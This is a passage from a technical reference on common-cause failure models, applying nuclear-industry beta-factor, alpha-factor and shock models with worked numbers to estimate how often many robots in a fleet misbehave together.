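To apply the beta-factor method to a fleet, the analyst treats each robot as a component. The earlier fleet has 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. If β is 0.05 instead of 0.1, an average of 9.5 robots misbehave independently on an ordinary day. On one day in 20,000, or about once in 55 years, the shared cause makes all 10,000 misbehave.

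The exceedance frequencies look like this:

| More than this many robots misbehave on the same day | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 130 days a year |
| 20 | about once in 3 years |
| 30 | about once in 55 years |
| 100 | about once in 55 years |
| 1,000 | about once in 55 years |
| 9,999 | about once in 55 years |

Separate failures almost never reach 30 in a day, and the shared cause never produces fewer than 10,000. The chance of more than 30 robots misbehaving is therefore practically the same as the chance of all of them misbehaving.

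Changing β does not fill the gap. With a β of 0.005, the whole fleet misbehaves about once in 550 years. With the 0.429 that Shorthill and colleagues calculated for reactor software, it misbehaves about once in 6.4 years. The choice of β, whether from records or a checklist, affects only how often the event happens. The number of robots involved is always 10,000, because that is the group size the analyst chose at the start.

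The predicted frequency of complete failure does not depend on fleet size. With the same Q and β, a fleet of 100 and a fleet of a million would both fail completely once in 55 years. This is reasonable for three channels in one room, which are all exposed to the same conditions, but much less so for robots. A million robots in thousands of buildings will encounter far more unusual situations than 100 in one warehouse, and most of those situations will affect only the robots nearby.

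Another problem is that robots from different makers are unlikely to have the same Q. Suppose makers A and D use the same vision network, and their robots misbehave with daily probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0002. With a β of 0.05, the network's shared failure happens once in 20,000 days by A's figures and once in 100,000 days by D's, although it is supposed to be one event. The NRC advises analysts not to group components that differ enough to need separate failure data. It also acknowledges that this understates the risk, because different machines can still share things such as maintenance practices. Separating A's robots from D's would remove the vision network's shared failure from the analysis, the event the analyst most needs to include.

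### Using the method as a first screen

U.S. plant operators have largely replaced the beta-factor method with models that allow partial failures. Despite the method's problems, the NRC still considers it potentially useful when common-cause information is limited or a simpler approach is appropriate. Some industries still prefer it. Schedl, Floetzer and Wind (2014), in *Quantitative Aspects of Common Cause Failures and Review of Commonly Applied Models*, compared several models for air traffic management equipment and found the single-parameter version the most effective for their typical applications.

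The all-or-nothing assumption gives an analyst a quick way to decide which of a robot fleet's shared components need closer study. The analyst counts the robots that carry each component and considers what would happen if all of them misbehaved at once. Suppose 300 cleaning robots share a battery controller, and the worst it can do is switch them off. An operator who can tolerate having all 300 switched off doesn't need to know whether the real number would be 40 or 250. But if 8,500 robots share a foundation model and could all move dangerously, the model needs closer study. This use of the method requires a complete list of the robots that carry each component, but it hardly requires an estimate of β.

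The nuclear industry has a similar screen for software. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, in which the analyst assumes that a shared software fault has disabled an entire safety system and calculates how much the plant's risk rises. They object that such a cautious assumption can hide the safety gained by replacing old analog equipment with digital, and can lead owners to pay for diverse systems to deal with failures that barely affect the plant's risk. A fleet operator could make the same mistake by buying a second foundation model for half its robots when a speed limit would have dealt with the danger.

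Overstating the largest event is at least an error on the safe side. The more serious objection is that the method can understate the frequency of smaller ones. In the example, each robot has a daily probability of 0.00005 of misbehaving because of a shared cause. One rare shock that affects every robot would produce that figure, but so would more frequent shocks that each affect a fraction of them:

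| Affected fraction | Robots misbehaving in each shock | Frequency of shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | once in 55 years |
| 10% | about 1,000 | once in 5.5 years |
| 1% | about 100 | once in 200 days |

An analyst who knows only how often individual robots misbehave, and how much of that is due to shared causes, can't tell these three fleets apart. The beta-factor method always gives the first row. Suppose the operator has enough staff to handle 50 misbehaving robots at once. According to the method, more than 50 will misbehave together once in 55 years. If each shock affects 1% of the fleet, this will happen almost twice a year.

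To keep the screen conservative, the analyst has to use the frequency of shocks of any size and assume that each shock affects every exposed robot. In the fleet where shocks affect 1% of robots, this would mean 10,000 robots misbehaving every 200 days, a hundred times the actual number per shock and too high for an operator to plan around sensibly. A more useful estimate requires records of how many components failed in each shared event, which the alpha-factor method uses.

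## The alpha-factor method

The alpha-factor method sorts failure events by how many components each one involved, so it can represent a shared cause that stops two pumps out of four. O'Connor and Mosleh call it one of the most widely adopted models of common-cause failure. U.S. nuclear risk assessments rely mainly on it and the closely related Multiple Greek Letter model. Its parameters are simple ratios of event counts, although analysts have to make many judgements to get those counts.

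### Alpha factors as shares of events

An event is one occurrence with one cause, whether it fails one component or several. In a group of m components, let n_k be the number of recorded events in which exactly k of them failed. The alpha factor for k is

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

If seven events out of ten involved one component, two involved a pair and one involved three, then α₁ = 0.7, α₂ = 0.2 and α₃ = 0.1. The alpha factors of a group always add up to one. A group has one alpha factor for each component, so a group of 10,000 would have 10,000.

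The beta factor is a share of component failures, whereas an alpha factor is a share of events, so an analyst can't use one in the other's formula. The three-channel records that gave a β of 0.05 give an α₃ of about 0.017.

### From event shares to probabilities

To estimate how often failures occur, the analyst combines the alpha factors with Q, the probability that a given component fails for any reason, because alpha factors alone don't measure frequency.

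Let Q_k be the probability that one event fails a particular set of k components, such as robots 1 and 3, and no others in the group. The method assumes that every set of the same size has the same probability. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k components out of m, so that a group of four contains C(4, 2) = 6 pairs. Each robot in that group belongs to three pairs, three triples and the full set of four, so its total failure probability is

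Q = Q₁ + 3Q₂ + 3Q₃ + Q₄

The formula for Q_k depends on how staff find the failures. In non-staggered testing, they test the whole group at once. Each of the m components fails with probability Q, so a round of tests finds mQ failed components on average. Each event accounts for an average of α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m of these, which means that a round finds mQ/α_t events on average. A share α_k of the events have size k, and they are spread evenly over the C(m, k) possible sets:

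Q_k = (α_k / C(m, k)) × (mQ / α_t)

In staggered testing, staff test one component at a time and check the others only if it fails. A test of robot 1 can find only events that include robot 1, and C(m−1, k−1) of the sets of size k do so. The share of such events among the failures found is therefore α_k = C(m−1, k−1) × Q_k / Q, which gives

Q_k = (α_k / C(m−1, k−1)) × Q

With the same α_k and Q, the non-staggered formula gives a probability k/α_t times that of the staggered formula. They differ because staggered testing exaggerates the share of large events. Staff find an event that fails one robot only when they test that robot, but they can find an event that fails all four by testing any of them. If the alpha factors come from staggered tests, the formula has to correct for this.

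*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) applies both approaches to emergency diesel generators. Plants test these one at a time, and if one is out of order, their operating rules require a check of the other within 24 hours. For failures to start, the paper uses Q = 0.00222 and α₂ = 0.00868. The staggered formula puts the probability that both generators in a pair fail at 0.000019, and the non-staggered formula puts it at 0.000038. The paper prints about 0.000019 for both, apparently because its calculation leaves out the factor k in the non-staggered formula. The choice is harder for other equipment because the failure records generally don't show which kind of test produced them.

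The non-staggered formula suits a fleet that its operator watches continuously, because the operator sees every robot at once and records each event once, however many robots it involves. The staggered formula would suit an operator who inspects one robot a week for hidden defects and checks the rest only after finding a defect. An analyst who applies alpha factors from staggered diesel tests to a continuously watched fleet should first divide each n_k by k and recalculate the shares.

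### A worked group of four

Suppose an operator runs 100 wards with four delivery robots in each and watches them for 580 days, which gives 58,000 group-days. The log contains 200 events, which involved 232 robot failures in total. Each robot therefore misbehaves on a given day with probability Q = 232 / (4 × 58,000) = 0.001, and the average event involves α_t = 232/200 = 1.16 robots. For a particular pair,

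Q₂ = (0.06 / 6) × (4 × 0.001 / 1.16) ≈ 0.000034

The same calculation for each size gives:

| Robots in the event | Events | α_k | Daily probability for one particular set | Number of sets | Daily probability for any set of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.000776 | 4 | 0.003103 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.06 | 0.000034 | 6 | 0.000207 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.000017 | 4 | 0.000069 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.000069 | 1 | 0.000069 |

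In any one ward, a single event makes two or more robots misbehave about once in 8 years, three or more about once in 20 years, and all four about once in 40 years. Separate failures that happen to fall on the same day add less than 2% to the rate for two or more robots.

The beta-factor method cannot represent the 12 double and 4 triple events. If the analyst counts them as total failures, β becomes 52/232, or 0.22, and the model predicts that all four robots will misbehave about once in 12 years, more than three times too often. Using the staggered formula by mistake would instead underestimate the frequency, at about once in 137 years.

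The operator in this example could have skipped the formulas and divided the event counts by 58,000. The formulas are needed when the alpha factors and Q come from different sources, for instance when a new operator knows how often its own robots misbehave but has to borrow the event shares from another operator's fleet.

The Multiple Greek Letter model describes the same events using ratios of component failures. In the example, 52 of the 232 robot failures came from events involving at least one other robot, a ratio of 0.224. This ratio is usually called beta, although it covers partial failures as well as total ones. Of those 52 failures, 28 came from events involving at least two other robots (0.538), and 16 of those 28 came from events involving all four (0.571). Multiplying the three ratios by Q gives 0.224 × 0.538 × 0.571 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000069, the same probability of losing all four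 robots as before. A group of two has only one ratio, so the model reduces to the beta-factor method. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, the official set for U.S. plants, gives values for both the alpha-factor and Multiple Greek Letter models. Alpha factors are easier to handle statistically because separate events can reasonably count as independent observations, whereas four failures from one event cannot.

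### Coding uncertain events

The log in the example is tidier than most. Suppose two of four robots leave their permitted area, and a third is close to the boundary when its log stops. If the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the third robot also left the area, the event counts as 0.7 of a double failure and 0.3 of a triple. Analysts record this as an impact vector, a list of the probabilities that zero, one, two, three or four components failed:

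(0, 0, 0.7, 0.3, 0)

Adding up the vectors for all events gives the values of n_k, which is why published counts often contain fractions.

The analyst may also doubt that the failures shared a cause. If two robots misbehaved an hour apart and the chance of a shared cause is 50%, the event adds 0.5 to the count of double failures and 1 to the count of single failures, because there is a 50% chance that it was two single failures.

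The NRC's coding assigns 1 to a failed component and a lower value to a degraded one. Degonish's list includes a 2008 event in which poor maintenance disabled one of five diesel generators and slightly degraded the other four, which were coded 0.1 each. The database records it as a common-cause event that affected all five, but the impact vector counts it as 0.66 of a single failure, 0.29 of a double failure and only 0.0001 of a total loss.

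The last figure comes from multiplying the four values of 0.1, which assumes that the degraded generators would have failed independently, even though the same poor maintenance had affected all of them. If they would instead have all failed or all survived together, the event would count as 0.1 of a total loss, a thousand times the last figure. The choice between these assumptions could matter a great deal for robots that carry identical software, since a near miss in one may mean that all the others came equally close.

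### Mapping data between group sizes

Plants have different numbers of generators, so an analyst who wants alpha factors for pairs has to convert records from groups of three, four or five. In a 2013 event on Degonish's list, two of a plant's four generators failed. If the plant had owned only two of the four, chosen at random, there would have been six equally likely pairs. One pair contains both failed generators and four contain exactly one, so the event adds 1/6 (0.167) to the count of double failures and 4/6 (0.667) to the count of single failures.

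Applying the same rule to the 200 robot events gives 100 single and 8 double failures in groups of two, so α₂ is 8/108, or 0.074. In the original groups of four, the share of events in which the whole group failed was 0.02. The difference comes only from the group size, so an alpha factor is meaningful only when the group size is given with it.

Converting data from a small group to a larger one requires an assumption about how the additional robots would have behaved. If a ward had only two robots and both misbehaved, nobody knows what a third and a fourth would have done. The NRC's 1998 guide has the analyst choose a probability that the shared cause would also have failed each additional component. With a probability of 0.5, a double failure in a group of two has a 25% chance of becoming a failure of all four in the larger group. With a probability of 0.1, the chance is 1%. An analyst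 can't tell from records of pairs alone which probability is closer to the truth, and the two results differ by a larger factor with every robot added.

### Adding a prior

When events are rare, analysts combine the counts with a prior, a statement of what they believed before looking at them. For alpha factors they normally use a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of shares that add up to one. Its parameters A₁ to A_m act like events that somebody has already counted, and the average of the updated distribution is

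α_k = (A_k + n_k) / (sum of all A_j + sum of all n_j)

Suppose the hospital analyst starts with a prior worth ten events, divided into 9.5 single, 0.3 double, 0.1 triple and 0.1 quadruple. Adding the 200 logged events gives 4.1 quadruple events out of 210. The prior lowers α₄ only from 0.020, the estimate from the log alone, to 0.0195, because the log contains 20 times as many events as the prior.

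For a group of two, the Dirichlet distribution is a beta distribution, which is unrelated to the beta factor. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) provides the generic prior used for the current U.S. estimates. For pairs, this prior has the same weight as observing 22.4 single failures and 0.469 double failures, so the estimate of α₂ is 0.0205 before adding any data on the component in question.

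This prior has a large effect on Degonish's result for diesel generators that start but then fail to take up their load. From 2006 to 2020, the records contain about 175 single failures of this kind but only two common-cause events. The 2013 event adds 0.167 of a double. The other, a 2015 event in which a design error had only degraded two of four generators, adds less than 0.002. The data alone would give an α₂ of 0.00096. Including the prior more than triples it, to 0.0032, and nearly three-quarters of the doubles behind that figure come from the prior.

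The prior and the data also overlap. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder used records from 1997 to 2015, so events from 2006 to 2015 contribute to both. The effect on any one component is probably small because the prior pools many kinds of equipment.

### The shrinking U.S. record

Idaho National Laboratory's database is the main source of alpha factors for U.S. plants, and it gains fewer common-cause events every year. Ma and colleagues give these totals for all types of component:

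| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Complete failures of the group | Complete failures as a share of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 15% |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 22% |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 18% |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 11% |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 15% |

The annual number of events fell by 90%, but the alpha factors may not have fallen, because single failures may also have become rarer. The share of events that failed the whole group shows no clear trend. The 2017–2020 share is based on two complete failures out of 13 events, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 45%.

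Analysts then have to divide these events by component, type of failure and group size. Degonish's tables for diesel generators list six common-cause events from 2006 to 2020. The NRC's earlier review found 138 from 1980 to 2000, though the two counts may not follow exactly the same rules.

Some of the recorded events may not be failures. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026), from the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the reactor company Westinghouse, counts 164 common-cause events for 2006–2020, coincidentally the same as the table's total for 1997–2001. In 53 of the 2006–2020 events, an instrument's trip setting had drifted outside its permitted range. Wishart and colleagues suspect that these were breaches of a limit rather than loss of function, and they suggest removing them. Doing so would have little effect on most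 published parameters, because the laboratory already leaves such events out of the priors and most of the estimates.

The laboratory updates its estimates every five years, using the latest 15 years of data. The current set covers 2006–2020, according to the laboratory's web page, which it last reviewed in May 2024. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues described the next update, for 2011–2025, as planned for 2026. That update will drop 2006–2010, when common-cause events were more frequent. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become steadily harder and say that it may need a new method.

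### Separate alpha factors for each cause

An ordinary alpha factor averages over all causes. If a badly maintained pump fails, the NRC's analysts estimate how much the mistake raised the plant's risk. They use alpha factors to estimate the chance that the mistake could have disabled the other pumps, which the NRC says often contributes substantially to how serious the mistake was. Plant owners objected that the average includes floods and design errors that had nothing to do with the maintenance.

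The causal alpha-factor model calculates a separate set of alpha factors for each of five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. For pumps driven by electric motors that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107 over all causes, but 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental causes. The overall figure is lower than these three because it is an average weighted by each group's share of all failures, and the component and "other" groups bring it down.

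The hospital robots show why an operator might want this. Suppose that 150 of the 200 events had mechanical causes, and two of those involved more than one robot. Software caused the other 50, of which 18 involved more than one robot. Overall, 10% of events involved several robots, but the share is 1.3% for mechanical causes and 36% for software. The operator can therefore reasonably let the other three robots carry on after a wheel motor fails, but has good reason to stop them after a software failure.

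In the example, every event had one known cause. Wishart and colleagues show that this is rarely true of the nuclear data. The database allows only one cause per event, even when there are two, as when a part wears out and fails because maintenance staff didn't replace it in time. The coding is also inconsistent. One common-cause event is coded as a manufacturing error, but the record for one of its three failed components gives wear as the cause.

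The failures with no identified cause include 437.6 single failures but only two common-cause events. This is probably because people investigate an event harder, or describe it more fully, when several components fail, not because unknown causes rarely affect two components at once. Investigators thus identify a cause for shared failures more often than for single ones, and this bias in the coding raises the alpha factors for the known causes. A robot operator would create the same bias by sending engineers to every multi-robot incident but only restarting a robot that misbehaves alone.

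Wishart and colleagues also object to the figures for extreme environmental stress, a category within the environment group. The category has 21 common-cause events and 63.6 single failures. Its α₂ is 0.219, more than ten times the generic prior's average. A typical case is debris clogging a plant's water intake. They argue that analysts should model the debris as a separate event and the failures as its consequences, much as an analyst of a robot fleet would treat a cloud outage.

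Dividing the data five ways also leaves very little in some categories. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle value. For 5% of them, the error factor exceeds 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20 and ask experts for one where analysts still need a number.

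### Choosing between parameter sets

U.S. analysts can choose from three sets of alpha factors, all based on the same 2006–2020 data. One uses the generic prior, another uses the causal model, and the third uses a different prior for each of five component types: pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. Ma and colleagues prefer the third, both for the plants' standard risk models and for judging individual mistakes. They consider the causal figures more uncertain because these combine data from dissimilar components and the cause categories often don't match the mistake being judged. The causal model is still being evaluated for judging mistakes, but nobody plans further research on it.

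The regulator's side and the industry's largely agree on this point. Ma and colleagues include several NRC staff, and both papers find the causal estimates too uncertain to rely on in their current form. Wishart and colleagues want to fix the coding, for example by letting an event count as half wear and half maintenance, but they acknowledge that this would mean reassessing every failure in the database.

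The choice between the other two sets changes the results. The alpha factors are 40–70% lower with the prior for pumps or generators than with the generic prior, 20–100% higher with the one for valves, and two to three times higher with the one for strainers. Adding the same plant data to each prior usually narrows the gaps, but the final figures for pumps and generators are still 10–70% lower than with the generic prior. An analyst can defend the component-specific set by arguing that pump data are a better guide to pump failures than strainer data are, though each prior then rests on fewer events.

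### A prior for robots

None of the five types matches a foundation model or a vision network well. A fleet analyst who borrows the generic prior therefore assumes that copies of a neural network fail together about as often as pumps and valves do. Comparing three priors for robots that work in pairs shows how much this assumption matters. The first is the generic nuclear prior. Under the second, every value of α₂ from zero to one is equally likely. The third represents an analyst who expects 40% of events to involve both robots and gives that belief the weight of ten events.

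| Prior | α₂ before any data | After 20 events, none of them double | After 1,000 events, 20 of them double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic nuclear | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| All values equally likely | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| 40% expected, worth ten events | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.024 |

After 20 events, the highest estimate is 12 times the lowest, although all three analysts have seen the same log. After 1,000 events, the estimates differ by about a fifth. In its first months, a new fleet will have logged much closer to 20 events than to 1,000, and nobody will have discovered the defects its robots share.

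British engineers have faced a milder version of this problem, because the country's advanced gas-cooled reactors are a small fleet with few failures. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that UK analysts normally use the beta-factor method and estimate its parameter with a scoring scheme called the Unified Partial Method. When they looked into switching to alpha factors, they could draw on decades of records from other countries' pumps and valves. Analysts who lack comparable records for robots should calculate the result with several priors and publish the whole range. If one prior gives 0.011 and another gives 0.133, a single figure would mostly reflect the choice of prior.

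## Extending the models from a few components to thousands of robots

Two hundred logged events were enough to fill in an alpha-factor table for hospital wards with four robots each. For a fleet of 10,000, the method would have to cover more combinations of robots than a computer could list, and it would need more parameters than could be estimated from a log. Other models describe the shock that causes robots to misbehave together, instead of every combination of robots it could affect, and need only a few parameters for a fleet of any size. But several of these models can give the same probability that any two robots misbehave together and still give vastly different estimates of the worst case.

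### Why the alpha-factor method breaks down

A fault tree needs a separate event for every set of components that could fail together. Four robots make 4 single failures, 6 pairs, 4 triples and one set of four, or 15 events. A group of m components has 2^m − 1 such events, so each additional robot roughly doubles the number:

| Robots in the group | Separate failure events |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 |
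| 8 | 255 |
| 12 | 4,095 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 | a number with 3,011 digits |

The figure for 100 components appears in NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide. Computers that store every combination of working and failed components run out of memory well before 100 components. Lagos and Ávila (2026), who calculate how long partly failed networks will keep working in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, point out that storing one bit per combination takes 128 megabytes for 30 components and 128 gigabytes for 40.

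An analyst who only wants to know how many robots misbehave can avoid the list by working with the size of each event. But a fleet of 10,000 still has 10,000 alpha factors, and a log of 200 events leaves at least 9,800 of them with no observations, so their values have to come from the prior. The usual Dirichlet prior also treats each size as a separate category, so events with 412 and 414 robots don't raise the estimate for 413, though an engineer would expect an event of that size to be about as likely.

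Borrowing data from small groups doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst still has to choose the probability that the shared cause would have failed each additional robot. Suppose both robots in a two-robot ward misbehaved, and the analyst wants to estimate how many robots the same cause would have affected in a fleet of 10,000. The answer is about 5,000 if the chosen probability is 0.5 and about 1,000 if it is 0.1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that choice. EPRI (2026) lists extrapolation from smaller to larger groups among the challenges in current nuclear estimates, where the larger group might have four or five components.

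### Counting a partial failure as a total one

The 1998 guide offers a shortcut for large groups. In a group of 12, the analyst models single, double and triple failures as usual and counts any event with four or more failures as a failure of all 12. This reduces the number of events from 4,095 to

12 + 66 + 220 + 1 = 299.

Analysts can still do something similar with current software. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that accepts fewer alpha factors than there are components. When analysts enter fewer, a single event represents the failure of the whole group.

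The shortcut overestimates how many components fail. In a reactor this may matter little, because a system that has lost four of its 12 valves may fail anyway. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, an analyst using the same cut-off would count any event involving four or more robots as a failure of all 10,000. In the earlier skylight example, 200 robots in one building misbehave together every 20 hours, and the analyst would count each event as a failure of the entire fleet.

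The shortcut also doesn't make the list manageable. A fleet of 10,000 robots contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. The analyst could keep the guide's proportion instead of its number and treat any event that affects at least a third of the fleet as total. That would limit the exaggeration to a factor of three, but there would again be an astronomical number of combinations below the cut-off.

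### Shock models

The general model of common shocks is named after the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin. In a Marshall–Olkin model, every set of components has its own kind of shock, which arrives at random at a constant rate and causes exactly that set to fail. One shock disables only robot 7, another disables only robots 7 and 12, and so on. The model can represent almost any pattern of simultaneous failure, but for m robots it has 2^m − 1 rates, so the analyst still has to list every combination of robots that could fail.

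The models that work for large fleets are special cases in which a simple rule generates all those rates. They assume the robots are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of an event depends on how many robots it involves, not on which ones.

In the lethal-shock model, each robot misbehaves independently at rate λ_ind, and shocks that affect every robot arrive at rate ω. This is the beta-factor method applied to the whole fleet, with β = ω / (λ_ind + ω).

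In the binomial failure rate model, shocks arrive at rate μ, and each one makes every exposed robot misbehave with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a shock affects exactly k of N robots is

C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k).

If a shock affects each robot independently with probability p = 0.05, a shock to 10,000 robots affects 500 on average and nearly always between 430 and 570. In a ward with four robots, 81% of the same shocks would affect none of them and would not appear in any log. The analyst needs only three numbers (λ_ind, μ and p) for a fleet of any size. The guide's rule for converting records to larger groups also assumes independence, with p as the chosen probability.

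A fixed p is hard to justify for robots because a bad map might affect 2% of them, while a bad software release might affect 90%. The natural extension is to draw a new p from a distribution for each shock, which then affects each robot independently with that probability.

Lagos and Ávila generate these random fractions with a family called Lévy-frailty Marshall–Olkin models. All the components share a stress level that never falls and can jump upwards. Each component has its own tolerance, drawn from an exponential distribution, and fails when the stress passes it. When the stress jumps by J, each component still working has probability 1 − e^(−J) of failing, regardless of what happened earlier. A jump of 0.05 causes about 5% of them to fail, a jump of 0.7 about half, and a jump of 3 about 95%. The analyst chooses how often jumps of each size occur. The family includes the binomial model,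 in which every jump has the same size, and the lethal-shock model, in which the only jump is infinite.

The shared stress level is only a convenient way to produce affected fractions, since robots don't literally have one. The model also treats the components that survive a shock as a smaller group of new ones, and in Lagos and Ávila's calculations a repair makes failed components as good as new. But a robot that misreads a reflection and returns to service with the same software will probably misread it again. The models are therefore better suited to estimating how many robots one shock will affect than to predicting a series of shocks with the same trigger.

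Exchangeability is a strong assumption too. Bäckström and colleagues point out that the standard nuclear models also require every component in a group to have the same failure data. Their software relaxes this requirement by letting the analyst enter the probabilities of joint failures directly, without deriving them from each component's total failure probability. That is practical for a few pumps, but for a fleet the analyst would have to divide the robots into groups whose members are alike, such as those with the same maker, software version and workplace, and give each group its own affected fraction.

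### Why adding robots does not average out the risk

Large numbers usually make outcomes more predictable. An insurer with 10,000 unrelated house policies can forecast its fire claims much better than one with 100. A larger robot fleet becomes more predictable only in the part of the risk that differs from robot to robot.

Let P be the affected fraction that a shock draws, and let K be the number of robots that misbehave out of N exposed. The variance of the share that misbehaves has two parts:

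Var(K/N) = Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)] / N

Here E means the average over shocks. The first part comes from the shock itself. It does not contain N, so it is the same whether the operator runs 100 robots or a million. The second part comes from individual luck, such as whether a robot was facing the window, and shrinks as N grows.

A shock that always affects 5% of robots has the same average effect as one that affects 50% of them one time in ten and none the rest of the time.

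| Exposed robots | Standard deviation of the share, fraction always 5% | Standard deviation of the share, fraction 50% one time in ten | Chance that over 40% misbehave, fraction 50% one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 15.0% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022% | 15.0% | 10% |

The chance that more than 40% of the robots misbehave is practically zero at every fleet size with the fixed fraction, but about one in ten with the varying fraction. Adding 999,900 robots makes no useful difference to the second figure.

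In a large fleet, then, the exceedance frequency takes a very simple form. Shocks that affect more than n of N robots arrive at a rate of about

μ × (probability that P is greater than n/N).

The whole tail comes from the distribution of P. This holds for any exchangeable group that could be extended indefinitely, because a theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that such a group behaves as if someone first drew a fraction at random and then let each member fail independently with that probability.

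The distribution of P depends on why one robot misbehaves in a shock while its neighbour doesn't. If 10,000 copies of a vision network receive exactly the same input, such as a date, either all of them will misread it or none will, so P is zero or one. If each copy looks at its own scene, differences in lighting and camera angle will cause some copies to misread theirs and others not to, so P will lie between zero and one. The operator can reduce the individual part of the variance by buying more robots, but can change the distribution of P only by changing what the robots share.

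### The same pairs and very different fleets

Nuclear analysts get much of their information from groups of two, so it is natural to ask what pairs can reveal about a fleet. Lagos and Ávila define a pairwise beta factor, which is the share of one component's failure rate due to events that also fail one given other component. Write Ψ(w) for the rate at which failure events, single or shared, hit a group of w working components. Adding the two individual rates counts joint failures twice, while Ψ(2) counts them once, so the rate of joint failures is 2Ψ(1) − Ψ(2) and

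β = (2Ψ(1) − Ψ(2)) / Ψ(1).

A shock with affected fraction P hits one given robot with probability P and two given robots with probability P². The pairwise beta factor is therefore also

β = μE[P²] / (λ_ind + μE[P]).

It contains the average of P and the average of P², and nothing else about the distribution. Many distributions share those two averages.

Suppose that in two fleets of 10,000, each robot misbehaves once in 1,000 days on average and β is 5%. The first is the fleet from the beta-factor example, where lethal shocks affect all 10,000 robots once in 20,000 days. In the second, robots misbehave only in shocks, which arrive every 50 days and affect about 500 robots each time. Watching any two robots would not show which fleet they belonged to, because in both fleets they would misbehave together once in 20,000 days. Yet the first operator has to prepare for the loss of the entire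 fleet about once in 55 years, while the second has to handle 500 misbehaving robots seven times a year but will practically never see 1,000 at once.

Lagos and Ávila compare six models in this way. They give all six the same pairwise beta factor, so that the models agree about every pair, and calculate the average size of the first batch, meaning the number of components in the first failure event. With w components working, wΨ(1) of them fail per unit of time in Ψ(w) events, so the average batch is wΨ(1) / Ψ(w). For 30 components, the results are:

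| Pairwise beta factor | Smallest average first batch (lethal shocks) | Largest average first batch (binomial model) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 15.0 |

They describe 5% as realistic, 20% as typical of poorly separated equipment, and 50% as a stress test. At 20%, models that nobody could tell apart by looking only at pairs of components already differ by a factor of nearly five.

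Their paper is about when to repair networks, and it covers at most 30 components. The table below is this reference's own calculation, applying their formulas to 10,000 robots with a β of 5%. The rates use the large-fleet approximation and are per mean component lifetime, which for a robot is the average time until it misbehaves.

| Model | Average first batch | Shocks affecting over 100 robots | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
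|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal shocks | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stable jumps | 1.4 | 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.053 |
| Inverse Gaussian jumps | 17 | 19 | 1.1 | 0.00064 |
| Gamma jumps | 84 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.0000037 |
| Exponential jumps | 257 | 27 | 0.71 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Binomial model | 500 | 20 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The four models in the middle differ in how the stress jumps vary in size. The row for exponential jumps (LFMO-C in the paper) is the easiest to check by hand. With β at 5%, 39 shocks arrive per mean lifetime, and each has a probability of (1 − x)³⁸ of affecting more than a fraction x of the fleet. The expected number of shocks per mean lifetime that affect more than half the fleet is therefore 39 × 0.5³⁸, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

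Ranking the models by the average size of the first batch would put them in almost exactly the reverse order of their risk of losing half the fleet. The model with lethal shocks has an average first batch of only 1.05, yet it is one of the two models with the most frequent disasters. Its average is low because some 9,500 robots misbehave one at a time in each mean lifetime, far outnumbering the rare shocks that affect every robot. The binomial model has the largest average batch and practically no chance of losing even a tenth of the fleet.

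The gap also widens as the fleet grows. Lagos and Ávila show that in the binomial and exponential-jump models, the average batch size grows in proportion to the number of components, while with inverse Gaussian jumps it grows with the square root of that number. Under lethal shocks, the average never exceeds 1/(1 − β), however large the fleet.

A pair of robots behaves the same way in all five models, but how often more than half the fleet misbehaves together depends heavily on the model. If the mean lifetime is 1,000 days, this happens about once in 55 years under lethal shocks, 52 years with stable jumps, 4,300 years with inverse Gaussian jumps, 740,000 years with gamma jumps and 19 billion years with exponential jumps.

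The models are much harder to tell apart at sizes that an operator might observe. Over ten years, the expected number of shocks that affect more than 1,000 robots is about four with inverse Gaussian or gamma jumps, and between two and three with exponential jumps. Nobody could choose between the models on that evidence, though their rates for losing half the fleet differ by a factor of more than four million. An analyst who fits one of them to moderate incidents and uses it to estimate how often very large ones occur is relying on a formula that the data hardly test.

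### What pairwise data can establish

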